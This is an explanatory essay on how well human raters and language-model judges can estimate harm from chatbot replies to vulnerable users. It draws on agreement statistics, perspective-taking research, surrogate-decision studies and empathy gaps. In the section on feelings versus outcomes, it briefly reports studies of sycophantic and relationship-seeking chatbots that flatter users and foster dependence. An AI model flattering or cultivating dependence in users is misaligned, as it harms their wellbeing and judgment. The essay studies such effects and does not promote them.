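# Can Human Raters and Model Judges Put Themselves in a Vulnerable User's Position?

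## What it means to judge harm on behalf of an imagined user

People ask AI chatbots about debts, diets, diagnoses and marriages, and a reply that is harmless to most of them can do real damage to a few. Developers, regulators and academic researchers therefore test chatbots for harm, and many of these tests require the rater to imagine the user. A crowd worker, a clinician or, increasingly, another language model reads a chatbot's reply and a short description of a person in difficulty, then scores how harmful the reply would be to that person. The person is usually invented, so nobody can ask them. Much of the evidence relevant to the accuracy of these scores comes from psychology, where researchers have long studied how well people judge states they are not in.

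A *vulnerable user* is one whose circumstances make a given AI response more likely to harm them, or make the harm worse, than it would be for most users. A man who has recently stopped drinking is vulnerable to a casual answer about moderate alcohol use, but no more vulnerable than anyone else to a wrong answer about train times. Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, uses a similar idea. Its *Guidance for firms on the fair treatment of vulnerable customers* (2021) describes vulnerability as a spectrum of risk, in which poor health, life events such as new caring duties, low resilience to shocks and low capability (weak numeracy, for instance) all increase a person's risk. The regulator's October 2020 survey found that 53% of adults had at least one of these characteristics. Most of them will not come to harm, but a tester who pictures vulnerable users as a small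 and visibly fragile minority is mistaken.

### From a prompt to a harm score

A person with heavy debts and no family support might ask a chatbot whether to take a high-interest loan to get through the month. Her question is the *prompt*, and the chatbot's answer is the *response*. The tester adds a *persona*, a written description of a hypothetical user, which here includes her income, her debts and her lack of anyone to borrow from. A *rater* (a person who scores responses) or a *model judge* (a language model that does the same job) reads this material and scores the response for harm, either as a yes or no or on a scale. That score is a *third-party judgment*. The borrower's own account of what the answer did to her would be a *first-party judgment*.

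In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) built almost exactly this kind of evaluation. They collected 2,700 Reddit posts about health and money, had a language model distil them into general questions, and kept six questions for each of eight themes, including debt. People with professional experience in health care or financial advice wrote personas of low, medium and high vulnerability, covering 14 factors such as income, debt and social network. Three chatbots answered the questions. OpenAI's o3 model then rated each answer from 1 to 7 on the likelihood of harm, the severity of harm and the adequacy of the safeguards, and used fixed rules to combine these ratings into an overall safety score from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). If likelihood and severity both reached 5, for example, the overall score had to be 1 or 2. The judge scored answers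 both without the persona (*context-blind* judging) and with it (*context-aware* judging). Answers to highly vulnerable personas scored markedly lower on safety when the judge had the persona.

Newer evaluations test whole conversations instead of single questions. For *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) had clinicians write 106 scenarios about troubled adolescents. One language model played the teenager for up to 20 exchanges, 18 chatbots took turns replying, and another model scored the resulting 32,555 conversations against 22 safety criteria. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority ran 960 conversations between chatbots and six simulated people in suicidal crisis, again with a model as judge. In both studies, models stand in for the user by writing her messages and by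 judging how the replies would affect her.

The reasons for using stand-ins are mostly good. Expert raters are expensive, and Kempermann and colleagues, who did not validate their judge against human ratings, point to the training that raters would need before they agreed with one another. Stand-ins are also faster, since no developer could recruit thousands of distressed teenagers for each new model. Real material is scarce too. The human conversations in *PSI-Bench* (2026), a test of simulated depression patients, come from actors and crowd workers because ethical and privacy barriers limit access to authentic therapy recordings. Simulated users also let developers iterate quickly without giving real people bad experiences. *DIAL* (2025), which presents a method for training such simulators, notes this benefit but warns that they should not entirely replace human feedback. Finally, nobody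 should show a suicidal person a message encouraging suicide to learn how bad it is, so first-party evidence is likely to be thinnest for the responses that worry testers most.

### What the score is a score of

Suppose the chatbot tells the borrower: "No. You can't afford this loan and it will make things worse. Call a free debt-advice service before you sign anything." She has been awake half the night, and the answer reads like a scolding. If the harm score estimates *how the response feels to the user*, it should be fairly high. If it estimates *what the user will do next*, the rater has to guess whether she calls the service or closes the chat and borrows anyway. If it estimates *whether the user ends up worse off*, it should be low, provided she calls and gets a repayment plan she can manage. A warmer reply, telling her that plenty of people borrow to get some breathing space, could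 have the opposite effects. She could feel better, take the loan, and then be unable to pay the interest.

The outcome is the hardest of these to judge, because "worse off" needs a comparison. If the loan would have stopped an eviction and she has no other source of money, talking her out of it might be the harmful advice. One way to write down the dependence is

expected harm = Σ P(action | response, person) × H(action, person)

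where the sum runs over the things she might do, P is the probability of each, and H is how much worse off it leaves her than she would otherwise have been. H can include distress as well as money. Two raters can agree completely about how bad the loan would be and still give different scores, because one thinks she will follow the advice and the other doesn't.

Instructions to judges often don't specify which of these quantities to estimate. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) prints a prompt for judging how far a response could cause harm "if read, believed, or acted upon by a user". Reading, believing and acting are different events with different probabilities. Kempermann and colleagues define safety as the safety of advice when the user acts on it, but this doesn't specify how much of the advice the user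 follows. Their persona James earns $18,000 a year from gig work, owes $3,500 on credit cards and asks what to do with a small inheritance. The chatbot tells him to put the money in a savings account while he thinks and, in the next step, to pay off any debt charging more than about 7 or 8%. Kempermann and colleagues count the savings advice as harmful, since his card debt costs over 20% and savings earn about 4%. Whether James loses much depends on whether he goes on to pay off the debt.

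Experiments that measure feelings, behaviour and outcomes separately find that they diverge. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants who talked with a sycophantic model (one that flatters and agrees) rated its responses about 0.4 scale points higher in quality but were about 0.5 points less willing to repair a conflict with another person. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to chat on weekdays for four weeks with versions of one model adjusted to be more or less relationship-seeking. Participants found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging, by 7 points on a 100-point scale, and felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to their psychosocial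 health.

The closest thing to a direct test of advice is a trial with 2,302 people in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). After a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o about health, work or relationships, about 75% of participants later reported following its advice, including 62% of those who called their problem very severe. Straight after the conversation, they felt slightly worse than a control group who had chatted about hobbies, but two to three weeks later the groups did not differ. On these figures, a rater who assumed that one in five people act on a chatbot's advice would understate the expected harm of a bad recommendation almost fourfold. That extrapolation is shaky because participants reported their own behaviour, they came from the general population, and a filter replaced harmful replies before anyone saw them. People may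 also resist poor advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) reports that they seldom adopt moral advice from an AI that justifies it badly.

### Agreement with whom?

*Reliability* is how much judges agree with one another, and *validity* is how much they agree with the right standard. It is hard to say whether the right standard for the borrower is her own verdict or her bank balance a year later. The arithmetic uses the verdicts of affected users as the standard.

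In a hypothetical set of 100 responses to people in debt, affected users call 20 harmful. A rater calls 10 harmful, including 8 of those 20.

| | Users: harmful | Users: not harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater: harmful | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Rater: not harmful | 12 | 78 | 90 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Rater and users give the same verdict on 8 + 78 responses, so they agree 86% of the time. That sounds good until one notices that a rater who never called anything harmful would agree 80% of the time. The statistician Jacob Cohen pointed out in the 1960s, as McHugh (2012), in *Interrater reliability*, recounts, that raters will agree to some extent even when they are guessing. His statistic, *Cohen's kappa*, subtracts the agreement one would expect from chance. If the rater scattered 10 "harmful" labels at random, both parties would say "harmful" on 0.10 × 0.20 = 2% of responses and "not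 harmful" on 0.90 × 0.80 = 72%, which makes 74% in total. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could have been:

κ = (0.86 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) ≈ 0.46

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By convention, values from 0.41 to 0.60 count as "moderate". *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a study of how surgeons read scans, uses this convention but acknowledges that its cutoffs are arbitrary.

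*Sensitivity* is the share of harmful responses that the rater catches, here 8 of 20, or 40%. *Specificity* is the share of harmless responses that the rater passes, here 78 of 80, or 97.5%. The rater therefore misses 60% of the harms despite moderate agreement with the users. Kappa doesn't show this because it treats misses and false alarms alike. If the rater instead flagged 20 responses and the users only 10, with the same 8 in common, kappa would still be 0.46 but sensitivity would double to 80%, a large difference for safety testing. *NPCBench* (2026), a benchmark for cancer care, sensibly reports sensitivity and specificity alongside kappa for its model judges.

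If a second rater flags the same 10 responses as the original rater, kappa is 1, yet both have missed the same 12 harms. Reliability therefore doesn't guarantee validity, and this can happen with model judges because their errors tend to be correlated. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports an experiment that gave seven model judges pairs of texts. The judges nearly always kept their verdict when an edit left the relevant quality unchanged (0.945 on a scale to 1), but they responded far less reliably when a small edit changed that quality (0.319). Steady verdicts alone don't show that a judge can detect the quality, since a judge that gave every text the same score would be perfectly steady. High agreement also doesn't make the raw scores safe to use. In simulations for *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), the risk of finding a difference that isn't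 there was often highest where agreement was "almost perfect", unless a statistical correction removed the judge's bias.

Published checks on model judges show respectable overall agreement, but the detailed results are less reassuring. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports kappas from 0.59 to 0.88 across ten healthcare studies comparing model judges with human experts. In SAFE-Teen, the chosen judge matched the majority of clinicians 91% of the time, but most of those comparisons concerned whether a criterion applied to the conversation at all. On the 58 comparisons about the quality of an applicable response, chance-corrected agreement was 0.66. For chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis, *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) reports an average kappa of 0.66 across three judges, with values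 from 0.34 to 1.00 depending on the judge and the criterion. However, kappa can be low despite high raw agreement when nearly every case gets the same label, and *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) gives this as a reason for reporting both.

Liao and colleagues validated the scoring guide by asking six experts whether they agreed with its definitions, and they mostly did. This supports the guide but doesn't show whether the model applies it correctly. All of these checks also use a clinician or another expert as the reference, and that person's view of the user's harm is itself a third-party judgment. SAFE-Teen is about adolescents, but adolescents did not check even the simulated teenager's messages.

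### Level, order and spread

When judges score harm on a scale, they can make errors that a single agreement figure doesn't show. Suppose five people in debt read the same answer about the loan and rate its harm to themselves from 1 to 7, and three judges try to predict their ratings.

| | Own rating | Judge with wrong level | Judge with wrong order | Judge with too little spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
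| Ana | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Ben | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Carla | 4 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Dev | 5 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Ewa | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Mean | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

A *wrong average level* makes every response look safer or more dangerous than it is, here by one point. This matters little if the tester only wants to know who is most at risk. It matters much more if the developer withdraws any answer that scores 6 or more, because Ewa's case now falls below that threshold. With a *wrong ordering of cases*, the average is still correct, but help goes to the wrong person, Carla instead of Ewa. *Too little spread between people* moves every score towards the middle, so Ewa again falls below the threshold even though the average is correct. If the tester knows the size of the error, adding a point corrects the average level. No such adjustment corrects the order, and stretching the compressed scores cannot separate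 Ben, Carla and Dev, because the judge gave them all the same score.

In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) found errors in both how leniently model judges scored chatbots and how they ranked them. He deleted the latter half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations and tested whether chatbots noticed that something was missing. On a sample of 50 replies, four model judges credited the chatbot with suitable caution in 66 to 84% of cases, while two independent clinicians did so in 52% and 70%. How lenient the judges were therefore depends considerably on which clinician is used as the standard. The ranking also changed when Afrasyab excluded the judge made by the developer of the chatbot that had ranked best, and a different chatbot then appeared least prone to overconfident answers.

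Variety among users can be lost when the personas are written, before a judge scores anything. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) describes 30 simulated users, made by crossing five psychiatric vulnerabilities with six conversational intents, and states that nobody has calibrated them to real patients. *SimAI* (2026) acknowledges that its simulated patients may miss the variety of real psychiatric cases. *VERA-MH* (2026), a safety test for mental-health chatbots, raises the concern that simulated users reproduce stereotypes, especially when a persona combines several identities. If every indebted persona is the same anxious single parent, even a flawless judge will miss harm to a borrower who is calm, articulate and about to lose her home.

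## Does trying to take someone's perspective make a judge more accurate?

The obvious way to use a persona is to ask raters to imagine being the person it describes, which psychologists call *perspective taking*. Experiments give modest support to the idea that people judge others too much by their own reactions, and that perspective taking reduces this self-centred, or *egocentric*, error. But reducing egocentric error does not always make judgments more accurate. A rater on a comfortable salary who imagines being an indebted borrower may rely less on their own reactions when scoring a chatbot's answer about the borrower's loan, yet score it no more accurately.

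### Starting from one's own view

*Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment* (Epley, Keysar and colleagues, 2004) proposes that people estimate another person's view by starting from their own, the *anchor*, and adjusting it in steps until they reach a plausible guess. In this model, people usually adjust too little because they stop at the first plausible guess.

Suppose a rater would find the blunt refusal of the loan only mildly upsetting herself, 2 on a scale from 1 to 7, and would believe any reaction from 4 to 6 in the borrower. Moving up from 2, she stops at 4. A rater who started from 7 would stop at 6, with the same beliefs about what is plausible. (In the dual judgment model of Van Boven and colleagues, the starting point is itself an estimate, of how one would react in the other person's situation.)

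To test the model, Epley and colleagues had students listen to answering-machine messages from a man called Tom. In one message, Tom tells a friend that a comedian is so hilarious you have to see him to believe it. Some students had read that Tom loved the show and others that he hated it, which made the same words sound sincere or sarcastic. On a scale from −1 to 1, students' judgments of what Tom meant differed by 1.13 points depending on which background they had read. Other students predicted how the friend, who knew nothing of Tom's evening, would take the message. The background should have made no difference to their predictions, but it shifted them by 0.61 points, so these students corrected for only about half of its effect.

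Time and motivation also affect accuracy. When students had three seconds to answer, they expected the friend to hear sarcasm in 66% of messages if they knew the background was bad and in 28% if they knew it was good. Among students told to take their time, the figures were 50% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. In another experiment, people tasted Coke and Pepsi, knowing which was which, and estimated how many uninformed tasters could tell them apart. Their average estimate was 65%, or 54% when the best estimate would win a $50 voucher. In an earlier pilot test with uninformed tasters, the figure was 50%. These were laboratory tasks with students, but crowd workers paid per item also have an incentive to answer quickly and may make similar errors.

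Egocentric error varies, however. In a visual task from *How to eliminate (and even reverse) egocentric bias in perspective taking* (Samuel et al., 2025), participants followed instructions faster from an avatar who shared their view of some cups than from one who could see only part of the display. As the title indicates, the bias can also disappear or reverse. Epley and colleagues expect their model to apply less to close friends, whose views people already know, and to members of very different groups, for whom a stereotype may come to mind first. A rater who imagines a user with psychosis may start from a stereotype rather than her own view, in which case telling her to set her own view aside would address an error she isn't making.

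Telling people to imagine someone else's perspective can reduce egocentric error when that error is present. Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018), in *Perspective Mistaking*, tested this with a story about a girl called Vicki, who puts her violin in a blue container and goes outside. Her sister then moves it to a red one without Vicki knowing. Participants, who knew about the move, estimated how likely Vicki was to look first in the red container. Across four experiments, those told to put themselves in Vicki's shoes gave estimates 0.28 standard deviations lower than those who were not. When people predicted the tastes and opinions of partners or new acquaintances, the instruction reduced their reliance on their own answers by only about half as much, and that reduction could have been due to chance.

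### Twenty-five tests of accuracy

Most research on perspective taking had measured its effects on the person doing it, such as more sympathy or less stereotyping. Eyal and colleagues tested whether it made people's judgments of others more accurate. They first asked 336 online workers to predict the results of such experiments. About 68% expected people who took the other person's perspective to do better, 16% expected them to do worse, and 16% expected no difference. The researchers had also hoped to find an improvement, and they ran so many experiments because they kept looking for a situation that would produce one.

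The first 15 experiments used standard tests with strangers. Participants named the emotion in photographs of faces, postures or the area around the eyes, separated real smiles from fake ones, or decided whether people on video were lying. One group had no special instructions. The other was asked to try to adopt the person's perspective, "putting yourself into the other person's shoes as if you were that person". This second group reported trying harder to see things from the other person's side (d = 0.49) and took longer to answer (d = 0.40), but was slightly less accurate than the first group (d = −0.26, 95% confidence interval −0.40 to −0.12).

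A photograph reveals little about a person, so the next nine experiments used people who knew something about each other. Romantic partners predicted how much the other liked 37 activities, from bowling to doing the dishes, or agreed with statements of opinion. Strangers talked briefly and then predicted each other's taste in films, jokes, videos or art. Business students played a manager and a boss in an appraisal interview and guessed what the other thought of the manager's chances of promotion. The instruction to take the other person's perspective again did not improve accuracy. Accuracy fell by 0.16 standard deviations when measured by the distance between predictions and real answers, and did not change reliably when measured by the correlation between them or the number of exact matches.

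Over all 25 experiments, the effect on accuracy was −0.23, with a confidence interval from −0.32 to −0.13. If scores follow a bell curve, the average participant given the instruction did better than about 41% of those without it. The loss is small and was inconsistent across experiments. One test of fake smiles showed a significant drop, and a repeat of the same test showed a significant rise. The data are therefore good evidence that perspective taking brings no general benefit, but weaker evidence that it reduces accuracy.

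Other instructions didn't help either. Telling participants to think especially hard, copy the facial expressions they saw, empathise, or consider similarities and differences didn't significantly improve accuracy. Telling them to consult their own feelings significantly lowered it in the one experiment that tried this, and telling them to rely on intuition did so in one of two experiments. In two of the experiments with couples, some participants had to recall what their partner had said and done in the past, or concentrate on the partner's thoughts, instead of imagining being the partner. Neither instruction made a meaningful difference.

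The instruction to take the other person's perspective lowered participants' confidence when they judged strangers from pictures and videos (d = −0.20). When they knew something about the other person, it raised their confidence very slightly, by an amount that could be chance. So there is only patchy evidence that perspective taking makes people confident but inaccurate judges. There is stronger evidence that people who knew each other were far too confident, whether or not they received the instruction.

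Israelashvili, Sauter and Fischer, a separate group in Amsterdam, reached a similar result. For *Different faces of empathy* (2020), 803 participants in four studies watched women spend a few minutes each describing painful episodes from their own lives, such as a parent's illness. Participants then rated ten emotions in the speaker, and the researchers compared these ratings with the speaker's own. The researchers told some participants to imagine how they would feel in the speaker's situation and others to imagine how she felt. Neither group was more accurate than the other, and neither was more accurate than a group without instructions in the two studies that included one. The researchers preregistered those two studies. Their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest gain or loss in accuracy, and nobody checked whether participants had followed the instructions. Still, the speakers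 explained themselves at length, which answers the objection that participants in the earlier experiments had no information to base their judgments on.

### Asking instead of imagining

The last of the 25 experiments compared perspective taking with *perspective getting*, which means learning someone's view directly from them. Eyal and colleagues recruited 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. One partner predicted how far the other would agree with 20 statements, such as one about wanting to spend a year in London or Paris. Some predictors could use any strategy. Others first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were the partner. The rest first spent five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements, then made their predictions in a different room.

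| What the predictor did first | Average error (7-point scale) | Exactly right, out of 20 | Believed they had right, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy | 1.46 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 1.71 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about half the statements (two groups) | 1.15 and 1.21 | 7.4 and 6.4 | 14.5 and 13.5 |
| Asked about all the statements | 0.88 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Asking cut the average error by 40%, while imagining increased it by 17%. Hearing an answer unsurprisingly helps people predict it, and Eyal and colleagues concede that the strategy is obvious. But the predictors don't seem to have noticed the difference in accuracy. They rated their confidence about the same in every group, and those who had imagined their partner's day overestimated their score by more than those who had used any strategy.

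Two other findings matter for harm testing. Predictors who asked their partner about half the statements became more accurate only on that half. Eyal and colleagues had chosen largely unrelated statements, so knowing some of a person's views may still help predict others, but only to the extent that those views are related. Predictors who had heard their partner's opinion on every statement minutes earlier still gave the partner's exact rating for fewer than half of them. A person's own words are good evidence of where she would put herself on a scale, but someone still has to convert them into a rating.

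People also ask others fewer questions than they should before predicting their views. In three experiments for *The Benefits and Obstacles to Perspective Getting* (2021), researchers at Tilburg University let participants question another person before making predictions. Only 26% asked anything when predicting how happy the other person would be with a division of money. Most asked something when the subject was prices or attitudes, but few asked thoroughly, and telling participants that asking was the best strategy didn't make them ask more.

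Participants who asked the other person made better predictions about prices and attitudes, but not about money. The money experiment is weak evidence against asking because only 12 people asked, the "other person" was an assistant following a script, and the researchers scored predictions against the average feelings of 26 other people. Participants also chose whether to ask, so those who asked may have differed from the rest in other ways.

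### When less bias means less accuracy

Eyal and colleagues explain their results with a distinction that earlier research had often blurred. Reducing a bias removes one source of error, but the judge has to put something in its place, and accuracy improves only if the replacement is better. Suppose a rater's prediction mixes her own reaction with a general impression of people like the user:

prediction = w × own reaction + (1 − w) × impression

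Here w is the weight the rater gives her own reaction, and an instruction to take the user's perspective lowers w if it works. If being refused the loan would upset the rater at level 3, and she thinks people in debt are desperate and would be upset at level 7, she predicts 5 when w is 0.5 and 6.2 when w is 0.2. If the borrower is really at 6, lowering w shrinks the rater's error from 1 point to 0.2. But if the borrower has heard worse from her bank and is only at 4, the error grows from 1 point to 2.2, even though the rater has become less egocentric.

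Something like the second case is common among people who resemble each other. Eyal and colleagues cite a 1987 study of married couples who would have predicted each other's preferences better if they had assumed that their spouses agreed with them. In seven of their own experiments, they told some participants to assume that a partner or new acquaintance agreed with them. These participants relied much more on their own answers (d = 0.64), but their accuracy did not fall significantly. Stereotypes can also contain some truth, so suppressing them won't necessarily help either.

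A defender of the instruction could fairly reply that vulnerable users are different, because a response affects them in a way it would not affect most people. A rater who assumes that they react as she does will therefore often be wrong in a predictable direction. When everyone errs in the same direction, any push the other way helps, as the cola experiment illustrates. Eyal and colleagues compare this to predicting tosses of a two-headed coin, where anyone who stops favouring tails will do better without having gained any insight.

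However, the improvement would be mostly in the average level of the scores, and a tester with some first-party ratings could make the same correction by arithmetic. The tester needs raters who can tell which replies would hurt this user, and none of these experiments gives much reason to think that raters gain this ability by imagining the user's perspective.

The instruction may still help judges who wouldn't otherwise consider the other person. The experiments didn't test this, because every participant in the control groups already had to predict what another person thought or felt. They show only that extra effort at imagining adds nothing once a judge is considering the other person. A parent writing in Behavioral Scientist's *Be Mindwise* describes going easier on a twelve-year-old's school essay than on a professor's paper, because a child who is learning to write needs encouragement.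 He already knew this and only had to think of it. A rater judging whether a loan answer is correct may forget that the reader has no savings, and a reminder to consider her could lead the rater to take that into account when scoring.

### Seeing what the other person saw

A 2013 experiment that Eyal and colleagues discuss seems to directly support putting oneself in another's position. Participants who took the perspective of possible partners in a money-sharing game were better at telling generous partners from selfish ones. But the partners were hypothetical, and the researchers used their own assessments of them as the correct answers. Evaluations that use invented personas and expert labels have the same weakness.

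The experiments in *Inferring Perspective Versus Getting Perspective* (Zhou, Majka and Epley, 2017) are more impressive because real people supplied the answers. Twelve volunteers rated their feelings about 50 pictures, from very negative to positive, while a webcam filmed their faces. Another 73 people then predicted the ratings after seeing the pictures, the films, or both. Those who saw the pictures were much more accurate than those who saw only the films, and adding the films to the pictures did not improve accuracy.

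The Association for Psychological Science's *To Understand Others' Minds, 'Being' Them Beats Reading Them* describes four further experiments that confirmed the advantage and showed that people underestimate it. When predictors could choose their method, only about half chose the pictures. Looking at the pictures still worked better even when the volunteers had tried to make their faces as readable as possible. In the last experiment, participants estimated how they themselves had felt a month earlier. They expected the film of their own face to help most, but they were more accurate when they looked at the pictures again.

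This doesn't contradict the 25 experiments, because the pictures showed predictors what had caused the feeling, whereas an instruction to imagine gives them no new information. Zhou and colleagues therefore count seeing the pictures as a way of getting perspective, although the predictor never asks the other person anything. They attribute the predictors' mistake to overestimating how much faces reveal and underestimating how similarly people react to the same situation.

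Harm raters usually have part of this advantage already, since they read the actual reply. Giving them a summary instead of the conversation would be a mistake, as would letting them conclude from a user's polite "ok, thanks" that the reply did no harm. The second point extrapolates from faces to text, but a terse message probably reveals no more than a filmed face does.

The user's circumstances are harder to reproduce. The predictors looked at the same pictures as the volunteers, in much the same circumstances, and were accurate because they reacted similarly. A rater who reads the loan refusal sees the same text as the borrower but doesn't have the borrower's debts. Eyal and colleagues give the example of a sighted person who walks around a room in a blindfold to learn what lifelong blindness is like. The experience may be a poor guide to the life of someone who has never seen.

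### Relatives who choose for a patient

Medical researchers have tested how well people can predict what someone else would want. When a patient can no longer communicate, doctors often ask a relative, or someone else the patient has named, to decide about end-of-life treatment. Under the standard of *substituted judgment*, this surrogate should choose what the patient would have chosen. To measure how well surrogates do this, researchers ask patients who can still answer which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, and separately ask the surrogates to predict the patients' answers.

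*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a systematic review, combined 16 such studies, which covered 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and 19,526 paired responses. Surrogates were right 68% of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them or when the two had discussed treatment preferences beforehand.

The figure is raw agreement, not corrected for chance. The patients' answers also concern imagined illnesses, so the surrogate is predicting what the patient says she would want, which may differ from what she would want once ill. And relatives have their own hopes and fears about the outcome, so a stranger would not necessarily do worse. Still, people who had often known the patient for decades were wrong in about one case in three, so a rater who knows the user only from a paragraph is unlikely to gain much accuracy by imagining the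 user's position.

The finding on prior discussion seems to conflict with the success of perspective getting among the 104 couples. The most likely explanation is that the couples discussed the exact statements they had to predict, minutes before predicting them. A family that once talked about "not wanting to be kept alive by machines" may never have discussed antibiotics for pneumonia in advanced dementia. This explanation would fit the result that asking about half of the statements didn't help with predicting the other half, though the review doesn't test it.

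Knowing what a patient wants does change what people think is right. *Decision-Making by Medical Surrogates for End-of-Life Patients* (National Bureau of Economic Research, 2024) summarises a survey about a hypothetical elderly patient with a physical impairment. When respondents did not know the patient's wishes, 72% said the surrogate should choose life-extending care. This fell to 23% if the patient preferred comfort care and rose to 92% if the patient preferred life-extending care. The results suggest that one clear statement from the person concerned can outweigh what people would otherwise assume, though the survey didn't measure accuracy.

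### Wording the instructions

A typical instruction might read, "Imagine you are this user. How harmful is the reply?" The rater has to make an effort that probably won't improve her answer, and she has to supply the missing facts herself. An alternative would be, "This user owes $9,000, has no savings and has nobody to borrow from. Below are comments from four people in debt on similar replies. How upset would she be on reading this one, from 1 to 7?" The second wording gives the rater information that the first leaves out, and it draws her attention to facts about the user that she might otherwise overlook. None of the experiments tested these wordings on harm raters, so we can only infer that the second would work better.

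The second version also asks only about feelings. Nearly all the evidence concerns what people feel, think or prefer, and the surrogate studies concern what they say they would choose. Whether the borrower ends up worse off depends on factors such as the interest rate and the chance of eviction, which a rater can't learn by imagining the borrower's state of mind. Raters should be asked about outcomes separately and given the relevant figures.

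The order of questions may also matter. Israelashvili and colleagues asked half of the participants in one study to report how they themselves would feel in the speaker's situation before rating the speaker's emotions. Their total error over ten seven-point scales was 19.8 points, compared with 18.5 for those who rated the speaker first. The difference is small and comes from a single study of 201 people, but a tester who wants to know the rater's own reaction can easily avoid the problem by asking about it last.

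Testers can also give raters enough time and, where first-party answers exist to check against, reward accuracy. They shouldn't weight scores by how sure the raters feel, because the correlation between confidence and accuracy was only 0.10 to 0.14 across the experiments with partners and acquaintances. Telling a model judge to answer as the user is a form of persona prompting, and experiments on people cannot settle whether that works.

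The comments from people in debt are the most valuable part of the second wording and the hardest to obtain. They need to be about replies like the one being tested, because someone's comments on a curt refusal may be a poor guide to how she would react to cheerful encouragement to borrow. Testers can't show the most dangerous replies to people at risk, so they would have to use reactions to milder replies, or accounts from people who have received similar ones, and then judge how well those apply to the reply being tested.

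## Why calm judges misread people in distress

The rater who scores the chatbot's answer about the loan is probably rested and fed, with no rent overdue, while the borrower is frightened and has been awake half the night. This difference tends to produce an *empathy gap*, which means misjudging the force of an emotional or bodily state one is not in. Psychologists call states such as hunger, pain, craving, fear and embarrassment "hot", and calm, comfortable states "cold".

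People in a cold state underestimate how much a hot state would change what they want and do, and people in a hot state underestimate how different things would look once they had calmed down. Both errors occur whether people are predicting their own reactions or someone else's. *Changing Places* (Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2013) gives examples of all four combinations.

| | Predicting oneself | Predicting someone else |
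|---|---|---|
| From cold to hot | A month before giving birth, women preferred to avoid anaesthesia; their preferences shifted strongly towards it as labour became more painful | People without a mug guessed that owners would sell theirs for $4.18; owners wanted $5.78 |
| From hot to cold | Hungry people may expect chocolate cake to tempt them even after a large meal | Owners guessed that others would pay $3.30 for a mug; the others offered $1.69 |

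Owning something, even a mug, makes people reluctant to lose it, and Van Boven and colleagues treat that reluctance as a hot state. Researchers have studied the cold-to-hot direction more, in which calm people judge hot states, perhaps because it bears on addiction and other behaviour in the heat of the moment. This direction also matters more for harm testing, where the judge is normally calmer than the user.

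Having been in the same state before does little to close this gap. In one experiment, participants took a memory test while in pain from ice water. Those who later explained their performance in comfort underestimated how much the pain had affected it. Only those who were again in pain from ice water judged its effect accurately. Van Boven and colleagues explain that strong emotions change what people notice, how they interpret it and what they feel driven to do, and that people have little insight into these changes. So besides feeling worse than the rater, the borrower may fix on the word "No" in the answer and never take in the suggestion to call a debt-advice service.

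### The judge's forecast of her own reaction

Van Boven and colleagues propose a *dual judgment model* of how people estimate the reactions of someone in a different emotional situation. The judge first predicts how she herself would react in that situation. She then adjusts this prediction for any differences she sees between herself and the other person:

estimate = predicted own reaction + adjustment for differences

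Suppose that being refused the loan in the borrower's position would upset the rater at level 6 on a scale from 1 to 7, but from her desk she expects only 4. She correctly judges that the borrower is more easily hurt than she is by one point, so she answers 5, when the right answer is 7. Her answer is two points too low because she underestimated her own reaction, and adjusting correctly for the borrower didn't fix that. She could have reached 7 only by also overestimating the difference between herself and the borrower by two points.

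A rater can learn from a good persona which situation to imagine and how the user differs from her, but not how strongly she would react if she were really there. This account therefore gives less reason to expect personas to help than the anchoring account of Epley and colleagues, in which judges start from their own present view and adjust too little.

To test the model, researchers approached people at a university gym and randomly assigned them to answer a short survey either before or after at least 20 minutes of vigorous exercise. The survey described three hikers lost in the Colorado woods without food or water. Of the people surveyed before exercise, 57% thought the hikers would mind thirst more than hunger, compared with 88% of those surveyed after exercise, who were hot and thirsty themselves. When asked to imagine themselves in the hikers' place, 61% of the first group and 92%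 of the second thought they would mind thirst more. In a statistical analysis, participants' own thirst was related to their predictions for the hikers only through their predictions for themselves, as the model requires.

These correlations are between answers on one questionnaire, so they can't prove which judgment came first. Someone who had decided that the hikers would be thirsty might have given the same answer for herself. But people do report following the order in the model. In another study, when participants wrote about how stranded hikers must have felt, 79% mentioned imagining themselves in the hikers' position.

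People mentally change places with others even when they could never be in their position. Van Boven and colleagues asked 139 students to think about either Tom, who had been through testicular cancer, or Sheila, whose son nearly died at birth. On a scale from −3 (not at all) to +3 (a great deal), women who read about Tom rated how much they had mentally changed places with him at 1.27, and men who read about Sheila rated it at 0.98. About half of the students could name an experience of their own that seemed similar, such as flu, a cheating boyfriend or anger at a professor over an unfair grade. A rater who reads about a user with psychosis may well draw on an experience that is just as different from the user's.

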